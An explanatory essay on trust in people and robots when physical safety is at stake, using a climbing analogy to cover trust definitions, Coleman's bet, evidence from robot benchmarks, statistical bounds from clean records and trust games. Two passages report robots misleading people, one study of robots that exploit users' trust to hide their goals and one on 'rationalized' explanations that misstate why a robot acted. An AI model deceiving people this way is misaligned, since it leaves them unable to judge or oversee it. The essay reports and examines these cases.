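# Trust in people and trust in robots when physical safety is at stake

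## What does it mean to trust someone with your safety?

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone when things could turn out badly. People trust each other with money and secrets, and also with their physical safety, as when a passenger gets into a stranger's car or a cook takes a knife from a colleague's hand. Robots now do some of what the driver and the colleague do. Philosophers, sociologists, economists and engineers have studied trust between people, and the younger field of human-robot interaction has borrowed their ideas to study trust in machines. Whether those ideas apply to machines depends on what trust between people involves.

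Rock climbing is a simple example of trusting someone with your safety. A climber goes up with a rope on her harness while her partner stands on the ground and feeds the rope through a braking device. If she slips, he can brake the rope so that she drops only a short way. If he doesn't, she may hit the ground. The climber is the trustor, the party who accepts the risk, and her partner is the trustee, the party she trusts. She is vulnerable to him because she could lose something important through what he does, and she does not fully know his ability or his motive. His ability is whether he can work the device and react in time. His motive is roughly whether he cares enough to keep watching her for an hour in the cold.

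### Definitions of trust

The most cited definition of trust comes from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another". The trustor expects the other party to do something specific that matters to her, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control them.

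Mayer and colleagues treat trust, the willingness to take a risk, as separate from the act of taking it. A climber can trust her partner while she is still on the ground, but she takes no risk until she starts to climb. She might trust him and still not climb because the rock is wet, or she might climb without trusting him because the tide is coming in and there is no other way off the beach. So watching what people do is an imperfect way of finding out whom they trust.

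Three years later Denise Rousseau and colleagues reviewed the literature of several disciplines and arrived at a definition that Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Normal acts of irrational trust*, call similar to the earlier one. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers adopts a version of it in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), where trust is a psychological state "comprising the intention to accept vulnerability" because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. The "or" matters for robots because someone can have expectations about a machine's behaviour without believing it has intentions. But Kuipers points out that Rousseau and colleagues clearly had in mind people who know each other.

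Engineers needed a definition of trust that covered machines from the start. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude in which someone who is vulnerable and unsure how things will go expects an agent, either a person or a piece of automation, to help her reach her goals. The paper distinguishes trust from reliance, a behaviour that may or may not follow from that attitude. An operator can trust an automatic controller and never switch it on, for instance because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

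All three definitions describe a trustor who has something to lose but expects the trustee not to fail them. In *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rezaei Khavas (2021) found much the same idea in the definitions that roboticists use, in which the human has something at stake and the robot's behaviour may or may not match the human's interests. Whether trust is a willingness, an intention or an attitude matters mainly for how one would measure it.

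Researchers also disagree about who or what can be a trustee. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition" towards her. In their example, a farmer who plants crops and needs rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is nobody to be vulnerable to. The climber takes similar risks, since a hold may snap off in her hand or her rope may have a flaw (though she might trust the firm that made the rope). Her partner is a different sort of hazard because he can choose what to do. A robot falls somewhere between the weather and the partner, and Lee and See's definition includes it because it does not require volition.

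Trusting someone is also different from finding them predictable. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, so they keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, a partner who always wanders off after ten minutes would be predictable, but not someone to trust with your safety.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes someone trustworthy, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three. *Ability* is skill and competence in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is how much the trustee wants to do good to this particular trustor, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. The partner at the foot of the cliff has ability if he can brake a fall, benevolence if he cares whether this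 particular climber gets home, and integrity if he keeps his hand on the rope because that is the rule, even when he is bored and she is out of sight.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A devoted friend may be bad at using the belay device, and an expert who is careful with everyone may feel nothing for the climber, though that is probably good enough for belaying. Mayer and colleagues think that a serious lack of any one of the three can undermine trust, but they leave open how low each can go. They also expect integrity to matter more early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, whereas evidence of benevolence takes a history together. Some people are also more willing than others to trust people in general, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust.

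Ability is also specific to the task. Mayer and colleagues would qualify the question "Do you trust them?" by adding "trust them to do what?" The climber's partner may be an excellent driver, but that is almost no evidence that he is good at rope work.

Lee and See translate the three grounds into terms that suit machines. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably it has done it so far. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers developed the automation and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The first two translations seem fairly natural, but the third loses the attachment to a particular trustor, over and above any profit, that benevolence between people involves. Designers decide a machine's purpose, usually before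 the trustor encounters it and often with profit in mind.

### Trust as a bet

None of this tells the climber whether to leave the ground. For that she needs some way of weighing her partner against the drop. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, argued that someone deciding whether to trust faces the same problem as someone deciding whether to place a bet. Three quantities matter: the chance $p$ that the trustee comes through, the gain $G$ if he does, and the loss $L$ if he does not. Gain and loss both count from the point where the trustor would be if she had not trusted at all. A trustor who neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake should go ahead if

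$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{G}$$

This is the same as saying that the expected gain, $pG - (1-p)L$, is above zero. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Coleman kept the idea in his 1990 book *Foundations of Social Theory*, and Gabbay and Leenders call it his classic model in *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*.

Suppose the climber values a good day on the rock at 1 and counts a fall to the ground as a loss of 99. The threshold is 99/(1+99), so she should climb only if she puts the chance of her partner holding her above 0.99. If she only wants him to carry her lunch, with success worth 1 and a squashed lunch counted as a loss of 1, the threshold drops to 1/2. Because the stakes differ, a partner with a $p$ of 0.95 at both jobs is worth trusting with her lunch, where her expected gain is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but not with the rope, where it is 0.95 − (0.05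 × 99) = −4.

The trustor can tolerate a failure rate of up to $G/(G+L)$, which is about $G/L$ when the loss is large. Doubling the loss therefore roughly halves the failure rate she can accept. At these stakes, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% reliability is enough to take her from breaking even to being clearly ahead.

The model separates what the climber thinks of her partner ($p$) from what she thinks of the situation ($G$ and $L$). Mayer and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their model, people act when their trust in the other party exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation apart from that party. Some researchers equate trust with $p$. *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (Carli and Najjar, 2021) reports that one of the most common definitions in artificial intelligence comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who treats trust as the subjective probability that another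 agent will do something on which one's welfare depends.

All three numbers are the trustor's estimates, and other people can manipulate them. Gabbay and Leenders studied network marketing recruiters, who used stories to make the downside of signing up friends and family look like a benefit. In the bet, the partner is also much like the farmer's rain, with a probability but no interests. A full payoff table would show what the partner gains or loses by letting go.

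### What physical risk changes

The US National Safety Council defines risk as "a measure of the probability and severity of adverse effects". By that definition, a broken spine is just a severe adverse effect. The formula can represent it with a large $L$, but the model fits bodily injury less well than it fits a lost deposit.

Averages are a much better guide for someone who can recover from a loss, and injury can be irreversible. In one of Coleman's own examples, a London banker lends a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 over the telephone. Suppose that the banker makes a hundred such loans with $G$ = 1, $L$ = 99 and $p$ = 0.99. On average, the gains from ninety-nine good loans cover the loss on the bad one, and the bank carries on. A climber who takes the same bet a hundred times has only about a 37% chance of never losing it ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). If she does lose, her good days do not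 make up for the injury, and she may be unable to climb again.

Money may also fail to make up for the injury. If no sum would compensate the climber for her death, it is hard to see what number $L$ should be. As $L$ grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, which implies that she should never climb with anybody or even take a taxi. Since people do both, either they treat even death as a finite loss when the chance is small enough, or they do not decide by this calculation.

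Often the trustor cannot describe the possible loss in advance. In Coleman's example of physical danger, a high-school girl lets a boy she hardly knows choose their route home, and he assaults her in the woods. The banker knew exactly how much money he might lose, but the girl, as Coleman points out, had no clear idea of what the attack would be like or how it would affect her afterwards.

There may also be no time to check. The banker could have asked for references before he lent the money. The climber can inspect the knot and the braking device before she sets off, but once she is falling she can only rely on her partner to brake. Learning by experience is hazardous too. Mayer and colleagues observe that an employee may first have to make herself vulnerable to a manager to find out how the manager will treat her. That is a reasonable way to learn about a manager but a poor way to learn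 whether someone can stop a twenty-metre fall, and practising on short falls only partly solves the problem.

People can fail to step in even when they have plenty of time. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. The crew's failure to step in is an example of overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the trustee can do. Calibrated trust matches the trustee's real reliability at the task.

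### Knowledge, control and complexity

More information helps with all this up to a point, but with enough of it there would be no trust left. *Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985) places trust between total knowledge and total ignorance. An omniscient climber would know whether her partner was going to brake, and could act with certainty. If she instead handed the rope to the first passer-by, knowing nothing about him, she would be in the kind of situation where, Lewis and Weigert write, "we can gamble but we cannot trust". They would presumably add to Coleman's bet the condition that the trustor has some grounds for her estimate of $p$.

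Complete control, like complete knowledge, removes the need for trust. If the climber could work her partner's hands herself, she would not need to trust her partner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. That may be too strict for climbing, where checking each other's knots is good practice and partners can still trust each other. But more control does seem to reduce the need for trust. Factory workers have little need to trust a robot arm kept behind a locked fence, though they do have to trust the fence to keep them away from it.

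Between these extremes, the climber still can't consider everything that might go wrong. Her partner might have slept badly, a dog might distract him, or a wasp might sting his braking hand. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann built his theory of trust on this difficulty. In *Trust and Power* (2017), whose half on trust first came out in German in 1968, he argues that the future always holds more possibilities than anyone can deal with, and that trust is a way to "prune the future" until a person can act. Lewis and Weigert, who draw heavily on him, say that to trust is "to live as if certain rationally possible futures will not occur". Prediction can also narrow the possibilities, but it takes time and evidence that people usually don't have. Trust starts from experience but goes beyond what that experience can establish.

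Coleman treats trust as the outcome of a calculation, while Luhmann thinks it begins where people can no longer calculate. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) even argues that trust is only possible where the potential damage may exceed the advantage sought. Otherwise the decision is a matter of rational calculation. By that test, letting someone carry a sandwich that is worth as much as it costs would involve no trust, though Coleman's formula covers it. Both would say that the rope case involves trust. The two theories are probably compatible, since Coleman's concerns when trusting is worthwhile and Luhmann's concerns how people manage to act when they cannot work that out. But Luhmann's account is uncomfortable where safety is concerned, because ignoring a possible accident does not make it less likely.

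Luhmann also separates trust from what he calls confidence. People go for a Sunday walk without considering that a car might leave the road and hit them. This is confidence, because they have not weighed any alternatives. Parents who hire a babysitter show trust, because they could have stayed at home and will regret their choice if something goes wrong. By the same reasoning, someone who books a driverless taxi trusts it, while a pedestrian crossing in front of it has made no such choice and may have only confidence.

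Lee and See apply the argument about complexity to machines. They argue that people need trust to guide their use of automation once it has become too complicated for anyone to understand completely. Few passengers could follow the software of a driverless car, just as few could fully describe a taxi driver's state of mind.

### What counts as a robot

Here, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts physically. "Decides" means only that the machine selects one action over another based on what it senses, whether or not it is conscious. Kuipers uses "agent" in a similar way, for anything natural or artificial that perceives its environment, builds an internal model of it and acts in pursuit of goals. Driverless cars are robots, and so are mechanical arms that pass tools to people. A program that only gives advice on a screen is not a robot, because it never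 moves anything, and neither is a crane that only follows its driver's levers, because it decides nothing. Many real machines, however, decide some things for themselves and leave the rest to a person.

Robots raise the climber's problem again because they act physically. Rezaei Khavas gives this as one reason for studying robots separately from other automation, since they move around and can injure people in a shared space.

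If a robot held the rope at the bottom of the cliff instead, its record of catching falls might be better than the partner's, but it would still differ from him in at least three ways that could affect whether the climber should trust it. First, the partner has a stake in avoiding the accident. He could lose a friend, damage his reputation or go to prison, while the robot has no body that can suffer and perhaps nothing to lose at all. Second, the climber can read a good deal from the partner's face, his voice and the way he handles the rope, while a machine may give her none of these signs or misleading ones. Third, other people may control the robot. The partner makes his own decisions, but a company may have written the robot's software and may change it overnight, and a remote operator whom the climber has never met may be steering it.

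## How do people judge motives and abilities they cannot see?

A climber can't observe her partner's concentration or his concern for her, so she has to infer them. People mostly rely on a person's track record, what others report about him, his role and training, how he looks and behaves, and the assumption that his mind works roughly like their own. Each of these can be misleading about a person, and some are much less informative about a robot.

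### Evidence about people

A track record is the most direct evidence. A climbing partner who has held every fall so far can evidently work the braking device, but he may have held only short falls, on warm days, with an instructor watching. A record is also weaker evidence of motive than of ability, because someone who intends to cheat has good reason to behave well until the stakes are high. A swindler may repay several small loans promptly to get a large one.

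People can also rely on reputation, which draws on what others have seen, but those reports may not be independent. If ten members of a climbing club call a climber careful, they may all be repeating the one member who has climbed with him, and they may also be his friends.

Role and training allow people to trust strangers. Passengers board a bus without asking about the driver's history, because an examiner has tested the driver and an employer can sack him. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, points out that people also trust each other to follow social norms, such as driving on the right, without negotiating individual agreements. But a licence shows only that someone passed a test, perhaps thirty years ago, and people can buy and wear a uniform without having the job it represents.

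The climber can also observe her partner. The smell of alcohol would be reason enough not to trust the partner, and a steady hand on the rope is mildly reassuring. Confidence is less reliable evidence, since a nervous beginner may be more attentive than a relaxed expert.

People fill gaps in the evidence by assuming that others think as they do. A climber who would be horrified to drop someone supposes that her partner would be too, and she has never tested whether he understands that falls injure people. The assumption is usually right, but he may enjoy risks that frighten her. It also makes other evidence more useful. A driving test takes less than an hour, and it is informative only because a person who stops for pedestrians on one street will probably stop for them on the next.

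### The same evidence about robots

A robot's reputation usually belongs to its model or manufacturer rather than to the individual machine. This can help people judge a robot, because thousands of owners may have used the same model. But much of what people know about robots comes from the firms that sell them, and a video of a robot folding a shirt once doesn't show how reliably it can do so.

Regulators can test a robot much as they test a driver, but it is harder to know how a robot that passes will behave in situations outside the test, because the examiner can't assume that it thinks like a person. A robot's appearance is even less informative. Designers choose whether it has a friendly face, and a steady arm is evidence about the motors but not about whether the software will notice a falling climber. Signals that designers tie to the robot's next movement can be more useful.

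### Reading minds into robots

People readily talk about machines as if they had minds. They say that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to get under the sofa, or that a driverless car "thinks" a plastic bag is a dog. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Andrés Páez uses "robot mindreading" for attributing mental states to a robot in order to explain and predict what it does. This could matter a great deal for trust. Páez notes that trust between people depends on values such as honesty and competence, which a trustor can find in someone only by attributing suitable beliefs and intentions to them.

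People talk as if robots have mental states, but whether they really attribute such states to robots is less clear. Many studies ask participants which mental states a robot has, and the questions may prompt the answers. Brain imaging avoids that problem, but the findings that Páez reviews are mixed. In one study, more human-like machines produced more activity in brain regions associated with inferring intentions. In another, people's brains reacted differently during rock-paper-scissors depending on whether they believed they were playing a person or a machine.

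There is also little evidence that mindreading leads to trust. Páez cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues, which found that people's trust in robots depended most on the robots' characteristics, especially their performance. Few of the studies it covered looked at people's attitudes, so the result may partly reflect what researchers chose to measure.

Páez's main argument starts by supposing that mindreading does build trust. Designers who want trust would then give robots human-like voices, expressions and reasons, which help a user make sense of a robot as though it were a person. Other researchers want people to trust machines because they can see how the machines reach their decisions and check whether those decisions are sound. Páez argues that these aims are in tension, because human-like features can make the real decision process harder to see.

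One of Páez's examples is AI rationalization, a technique that Upol Ehsan and colleagues introduced in 2018. The software produces the explanation a person might have given for the same action, rather than describing how the machine chose it. Suppose a robot holding a climber's rope stops letting it out and says it was worried about a loose rock, when it actually stopped because a tension reading crossed a threshold. The climber would then expect the robot to watch for loose rock, which it has never done. A live display of the tension reading would be accurate, but she would find it hard to infer from it that the robot has a mind.

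People also give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions, and Páez discusses a worry raised by John Zerilli and colleagues that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that people do not meet. In ordinary conversation we are entitled to believe what others tell us unless we have reason to doubt it, and perhaps the user of a companion robot could do the same. But Páez thinks this is not enough when the stakes are high, as in medicine, where users will demand reasons that match how the decision was really made. The stakes are surely as high when someone is holding a climber's rope. A false explanation is also more harmful from a robot than from a person. If the human partner misreports why he stopped, the climber can still rely on what she knows about how people behave around loose rock, whereas the robot's explanation may be nearly all she has to go on.

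Páez does not claim the two aims are incompatible in principle. How much opacity is tolerable depends on the robot's purpose and what could go wrong.

### What people carry over to a new task

People often have to judge how well a robot will do a job they have not seen it do. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied this with 400 people who played an online game with a simulated drone. In each round, the drone had to go to one of two places, and the participant could let it choose or give up some points to take control.

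The drone first searched for targets in different kinds of weather. The researchers varied its capability, so that in rain one version succeeded 83% of the time and another never did. They also varied its intention, which here meant how much risk it took. Some versions chose the place with more targets even when failure was likely, and others avoided the risk. Participants saw the results of five rounds of searching, then decided whether to trust the same drone with mapping and with fighting fires. They saw no results for those tasks.

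Mapping required much the same capability as searching, since both involved taking photographs in bad weather, but it involved a choice between accuracy and coverage rather than a choice about risk. Firefighting required a different capability but involved the same choice about risk. Participants carried over more of their beliefs about the drone where the tasks were alike, so those ratings changed less. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of its capability changed by an average of 0.14 between searching and mapping and 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of its intention changed by 0.22 for mapping but only 0.16 for firefighting. These differences are small, but they suggest that people keep separate estimates of what a robot can do and what it is trying to do.

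People's estimates of the drone's capability and intention both affected whether they delegated to it. Participants who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a drone that seemed willing to take risks, and cautious participants were less willing. A statistical model predicted participants' decisions better when it included capability and intention as well as reported trust. So asking people only whether they trust a robot misses some of what determines whether they will let it act.

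The experiment also shows how a track record can mislead. One version of the drone had low capability but chose safe locations, so it succeeded more often than its capability would suggest. Only about half of the participants who played with it recognised it as both incapable and cautious. Xie and colleagues told another group that a human player was choosing the locations, although the same software was doing so. Only a quarter of that group judged the player correctly, and more than half thought the player was highly capable and cautious.

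People who believed they had a human partner also reported more trust and rated the partner's decisions as more similar to their own. Since the partner's behaviour was identical, the higher similarity ratings must have come from what they assumed about people. But they did not delegate significantly more often. That may not hold when people are in physical danger, because these participants had only points and a possible $10 bonus at stake.

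### Why robot skill is uneven

The study shows what people carry over from one task to another, but not whether they are right to do so. With a person, it is often reasonable. Mayer and colleagues are correct that ability is specific to the task, but human abilities tend to go together because they draw on the same eyes, hands and general understanding of physical objects. For example, anyone who can play a tune on a piano can almost certainly put a shirt in a washing machine.

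A robot that does one task perfectly can fail at another. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested how well AI models that mainly produce text and code could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

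Physical robots show a similar pattern. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes October tests of an earlier OpenAI model on eight robot platforms. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Small differences in equipment also affected the results. With a single arm, the model could not put a flower in a vase because the vase's mouth was out of the wrist camera's view. On a robot with two arms, it moved the spare arm to get a better view and succeeded.

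Robots' skills are uneven partly because they depend heavily on the examples available. On one set of simulated tasks in the same study, access to demonstrations raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%, but demonstrations helped less as tasks became less like the ones demonstrated. Skill also depends on how engineers connect the parts of the system. The AI developer Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller.

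People also can't easily guess which tasks will be hard for a robot. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what simple robots could do. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. A different robot is excellent at moving blocks but can't insert a plug.

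These gaps are narrowing quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 25% to 43% in three months. The best system still falls below 80% on more than half the tasks, and 80% is far short of the 99% that the climber needed from her partner.

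A robot's success at a task may also not show whether it is safe. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes the robot moving a book in a simulated apartment while its arm knocked other things off the desk and its elbow pushed the monitor out of place. Someone sitting at that desk would care more about these collisions than about whether the robot moved the book.

### How much a clean record proves

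If success at other tasks is weak evidence, the trustor needs a record at the task in hand. Suppose that a trustee has caught $n$ falls without a failure, and that each catch has the same unknown chance $p$ of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean catches in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely such a record becomes. To find the failure rate at which its chance has dropped to 5%, set

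$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3, and the approximation is good once $n$ is above about 30. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

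After 300 catches without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this means that if the rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. The true rate could be much lower.

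At the stakes in Coleman's bet, the climber could accept a failure rate of up to 1%. Her partner would need about 300 catches without a failure before his record alone could justify trusting him. If he has held 20 falls, the upper bound on his failure rate is still about 14%. Most people's records are too short to establish such reliability, which is a good reason to use other evidence as well. Zhao and colleagues describe a formal way to combine test results with whatever limited confidence assessors can justify beforehand.

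Robots can build longer records by pooling them. If 100 identical robots each make 300 clean catches, together they have 30,000, and the bound on their failure rate falls to 3/30,000, or 0.01%. No human partner could match that. Kuipers notes that engineers can copy a robot's computational state, unlike a person's. When self-driving cars share the same knowledge of how to behave, one car's conduct is evidence about all the others.

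Even pooled records take a long time to rule out very rare accidents. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for verifying the safety of driverless cars, puts the fatality rate for human drivers at one per 100 million miles. By its figures, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they do better. The formula gives almost the same rate, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 per 100 million.

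A record may look clean because nobody checked carefully for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a trial detected no harm. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A climber should ask the same about the 30,000 catches, and might also ask whether a remote operator helped with the difficult ones.

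The kind of failure also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) imagine a safety monitor in a driverless car that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. It intervenes needlessly twice and misses a real danger twice. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show which errors were merely annoying and which could kill someone. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who work from such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

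### Updates, new surroundings and shared faults

The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If the manufacturer updates the 100 robots tonight, they will look the same tomorrow, but the bound of 0.01% will describe software they no longer run. At ten catches a day each, they would need thirty days to make another 30,000 catches, so with monthly updates they would hardly ever have a full record for their current software.

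An update can make a robot better. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), describes tests in which two OpenAI models released two months apart attempted the same 16 tasks on a two-armed robot. The average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2%, so anyone who relied on the old record would have trusted the new version too little. But an average can rise while performance at one task gets worse, and that task could be the only one the climber cares about.

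Zhao and colleagues show how assessors can still use the old record after a change if they know something about how the old and new failure rates are related, for example that the new version is unlikely to be worse. The assessors need separate grounds for believing this, and the climber has to trust the people who supply those grounds.

A past record also becomes weaker evidence when the surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues treat driving in another country much like a major software update, because either can change how often a car fails. If all 30,000 catches took place indoors on dry ropes, they are poor evidence about catches on an icy rope on a mountain.

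Records from simulations are especially likely to overstate a robot's ability, because many simulators pause while the software works out what to do. On a real humanoid robot, GPT-6-Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating. In a simulated kitchen where the clock kept running, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about another 90 seconds and the egg charred. A robot that slow could not stop a climber's fall in time.

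Robots that run the same software also share its faults. If the software misjudges how well the brake grips an icy rope, all 100 robots would make the same mistake and could drop every climber who fell on the first icy morning, whereas 100 human partners would probably vary in how well they handled the ice. Thirty thousand catches on dry rope would not have revealed the fault, because dry rope never triggers it, however many robots are tested. *Certified Control* reports that Tesla owners posted demonstrations of their own cars repeating mistakes that had already led to fatal accidents.

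Because the robots are copies, engineers who find a fault can correct it in all of them at once, whereas each careless human partner needs separate retraining. But the correction is another update, so people need new evidence that it works.

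## Is deciding to trust a robot like deciding to trust a person?

Coleman's bet includes the climber's gains and losses but not her partner's, which may affect what he chooses to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect each other, puts both people's payoffs in one table. Most game theorists who study trust have studied people exchanging money, so their results may not apply to a robot holding a rope.

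### The trust game

In a trust game, the trustor first decides whether to trust, and the trustee then decides whether to honor that trust. In this table, $A$ is the trustor's payoff and $B$ is the trustee's.

| | Trustee comes through | Trustee fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor trusts | $A_{11}$, $B_{11}$ | $A_{12}$, $B_{12}$ |
| Trustor does not trust | $A_{21}$, $B_{21}$ | $A_{22}$, $B_{22}$ |

The bottom row has two columns because the trustor may care what the trustee would have done. If she turns down a partner and later learns that he is excellent, she may regret it.

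Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, list four conditions that game theorists commonly use to decide whether a table like this describes trust:

- *Exposure*: if the trustor trusts and the trustee fails her, she ends up worse off than if she had not trusted ($A_{12}$ is below both $A_{21}$ and $A_{22}$).
- *Improvement*: if she trusts and the trustee comes through, she ends up better off than if she had not trusted ($A_{11}$ is above both $A_{21}$ and $A_{22}$).
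- *Temptation*: once she has trusted, the trustee gains more by failing her than by coming through ($B_{12} > B_{11}$).
- *Mutual gain*: the trustee prefers coming through to not having her trust at all ($B_{11}$ is above both $B_{21}$ and $B_{22}$). Not all game theorists require this.

In *Trust versus Rationality*, the psychologists Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe a simple version with money. The trustor has five dollars, which she can keep or pass to a stranger. If she passes the money on, the experimenters increase it to twenty dollars, and the stranger can either send ten back or keep everything. This meets all four conditions. The trustor risks losing her five dollars for the chance to end up with ten. The stranger gets twenty by keeping the money, ten by sharing it, and nothing if the trustor never passes it on.

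If both players care only about money and will never meet again, the stranger will keep the twenty dollars. The trustor can predict this, so she should keep her five dollars. Game theorists call this solution, found by reasoning backwards from the last move, a subgame perfect equilibrium. Yet in two studies with this game, 64% and 56% of participants passed the money on.

The game also leaves out ability. Anyone can hand back ten dollars, so a stranger who keeps the money has chosen to. A climbing partner may want to catch a fall and still fumble the brake.

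### Does the trustee have to be tempted?

The roboticist Alan Wagner set out conditions for trust that say nothing about temptation. He wanted robots to be able to recognise when someone is trusting them, so that a robot could warn a person who trusts it too much. Wagner and Robinette (2016), in *Towards Robots that Trust*, define trust as a belief that the trustee will act in a way that reduces the trustor's risk, and derive five conditions from it:

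1. The trustee does not act before the trustor.
2. If the trustor trusts, her payoff depends on the trustee. Formally, $A_{11} - A_{12} > \varepsilon_1$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the smallest loss that would affect her decision.
3. If she does not trust, her payoff hardly depends on the trustee. Formally, $|A_{21} - A_{22}| < \varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is the largest difference that she would still regard as free of risk.
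4. She prefers fulfilled trust to not trusting, and not trusting to broken trust.
5. She believes that the trustee is likely enough to come through.

The fourth condition combines exposure and improvement. All five conditions are about the trustor's payoffs and beliefs or the order of events, so they apply equally well to a trustee with no interests of its own.

Wagner and Robinette use the example of a trust fall, in which one person leans backwards and another catches her. Falling over broken glass is riskier than falling over grass, however good the catcher is.

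In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) tested whether these conditions match what people ordinarily call trust. They asked 128 people to read short stories about two characters and say whether a character's choice showed trust. When a story met the conditions, 93% of responses agreed that it involved trust. When a story broke them, only 66% agreed that it did not, so the conditions exclude some choices that people call trust. The stories differed in the trustor's payoffs, so the test can't show whether adding temptation would have improved the match.

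One can reasonably argue that trust requires the trustee to be tempted to betray it. Without that temptation, the trustor can rely on the trustee's self-interest and needs no opinion of his character. Dunning and colleagues say we should use a word other than trust when one person has enough leverage to force another to be trustworthy.

But this would exclude many cases in which people trust each other with their safety. A climbing partner gains nothing by dropping someone, and neither does the catcher in a trust fall. Razin and Feigh wrote 34 scenarios involving trust in people or machines, and in seven of them the situation implied that the trustee was not tempted. They conclude that temptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. They also point out that the standard theory is self-defeating, because if every trustee is both tempted and self-interested, nobody should ever trust.

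Whether a trusted person is tempted to fail the trustor depends on what counts as failing. A climber's partner has no temptation to let go of the rope, but he may well want to put his cold hands in his pockets. He would usually get away with it, because climbers rarely fall. Where safety is concerned, people are probably tempted to be careless more often than to be cruel.

A robot can work against the person who trusts it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) examines robots that know a person's goal while the person does not know theirs. One kind of robot planned its actions on the assumption that the person was trusting, meaning that she interprets its actions as if it were not trying to influence her beliefs about its goal. In a user study, these robots convinced people that the robot did not share their goal, and the people became more involved in the task. The researchers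 see a benefit in this, since it can stop a robot from helping too much. But the robots misled people to achieve it, and they did so because of their objective and their model of the user, not because of greed or any other human temptation.

### Who controls the outcome?

A payoff table shows what each party gets but not how far each is responsible for it. In the 1950s the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed interdependence theory, which divides a person's payoffs according to who controls them. Razin and Feigh apply it to a driver deciding whether to let her car drive itself. Her payoffs include feelings such as regret as well as practical losses.

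| | Car is reliable | Car fails |
|---|---|---|
| She lets the car drive | 50 | −100 |
| She drives herself | −50 | 30 |

The −50 represents having an accident while driving herself and regretting that she did not trust the car. The 30 represents her satisfaction at learning that she was right to refuse a faulty car.

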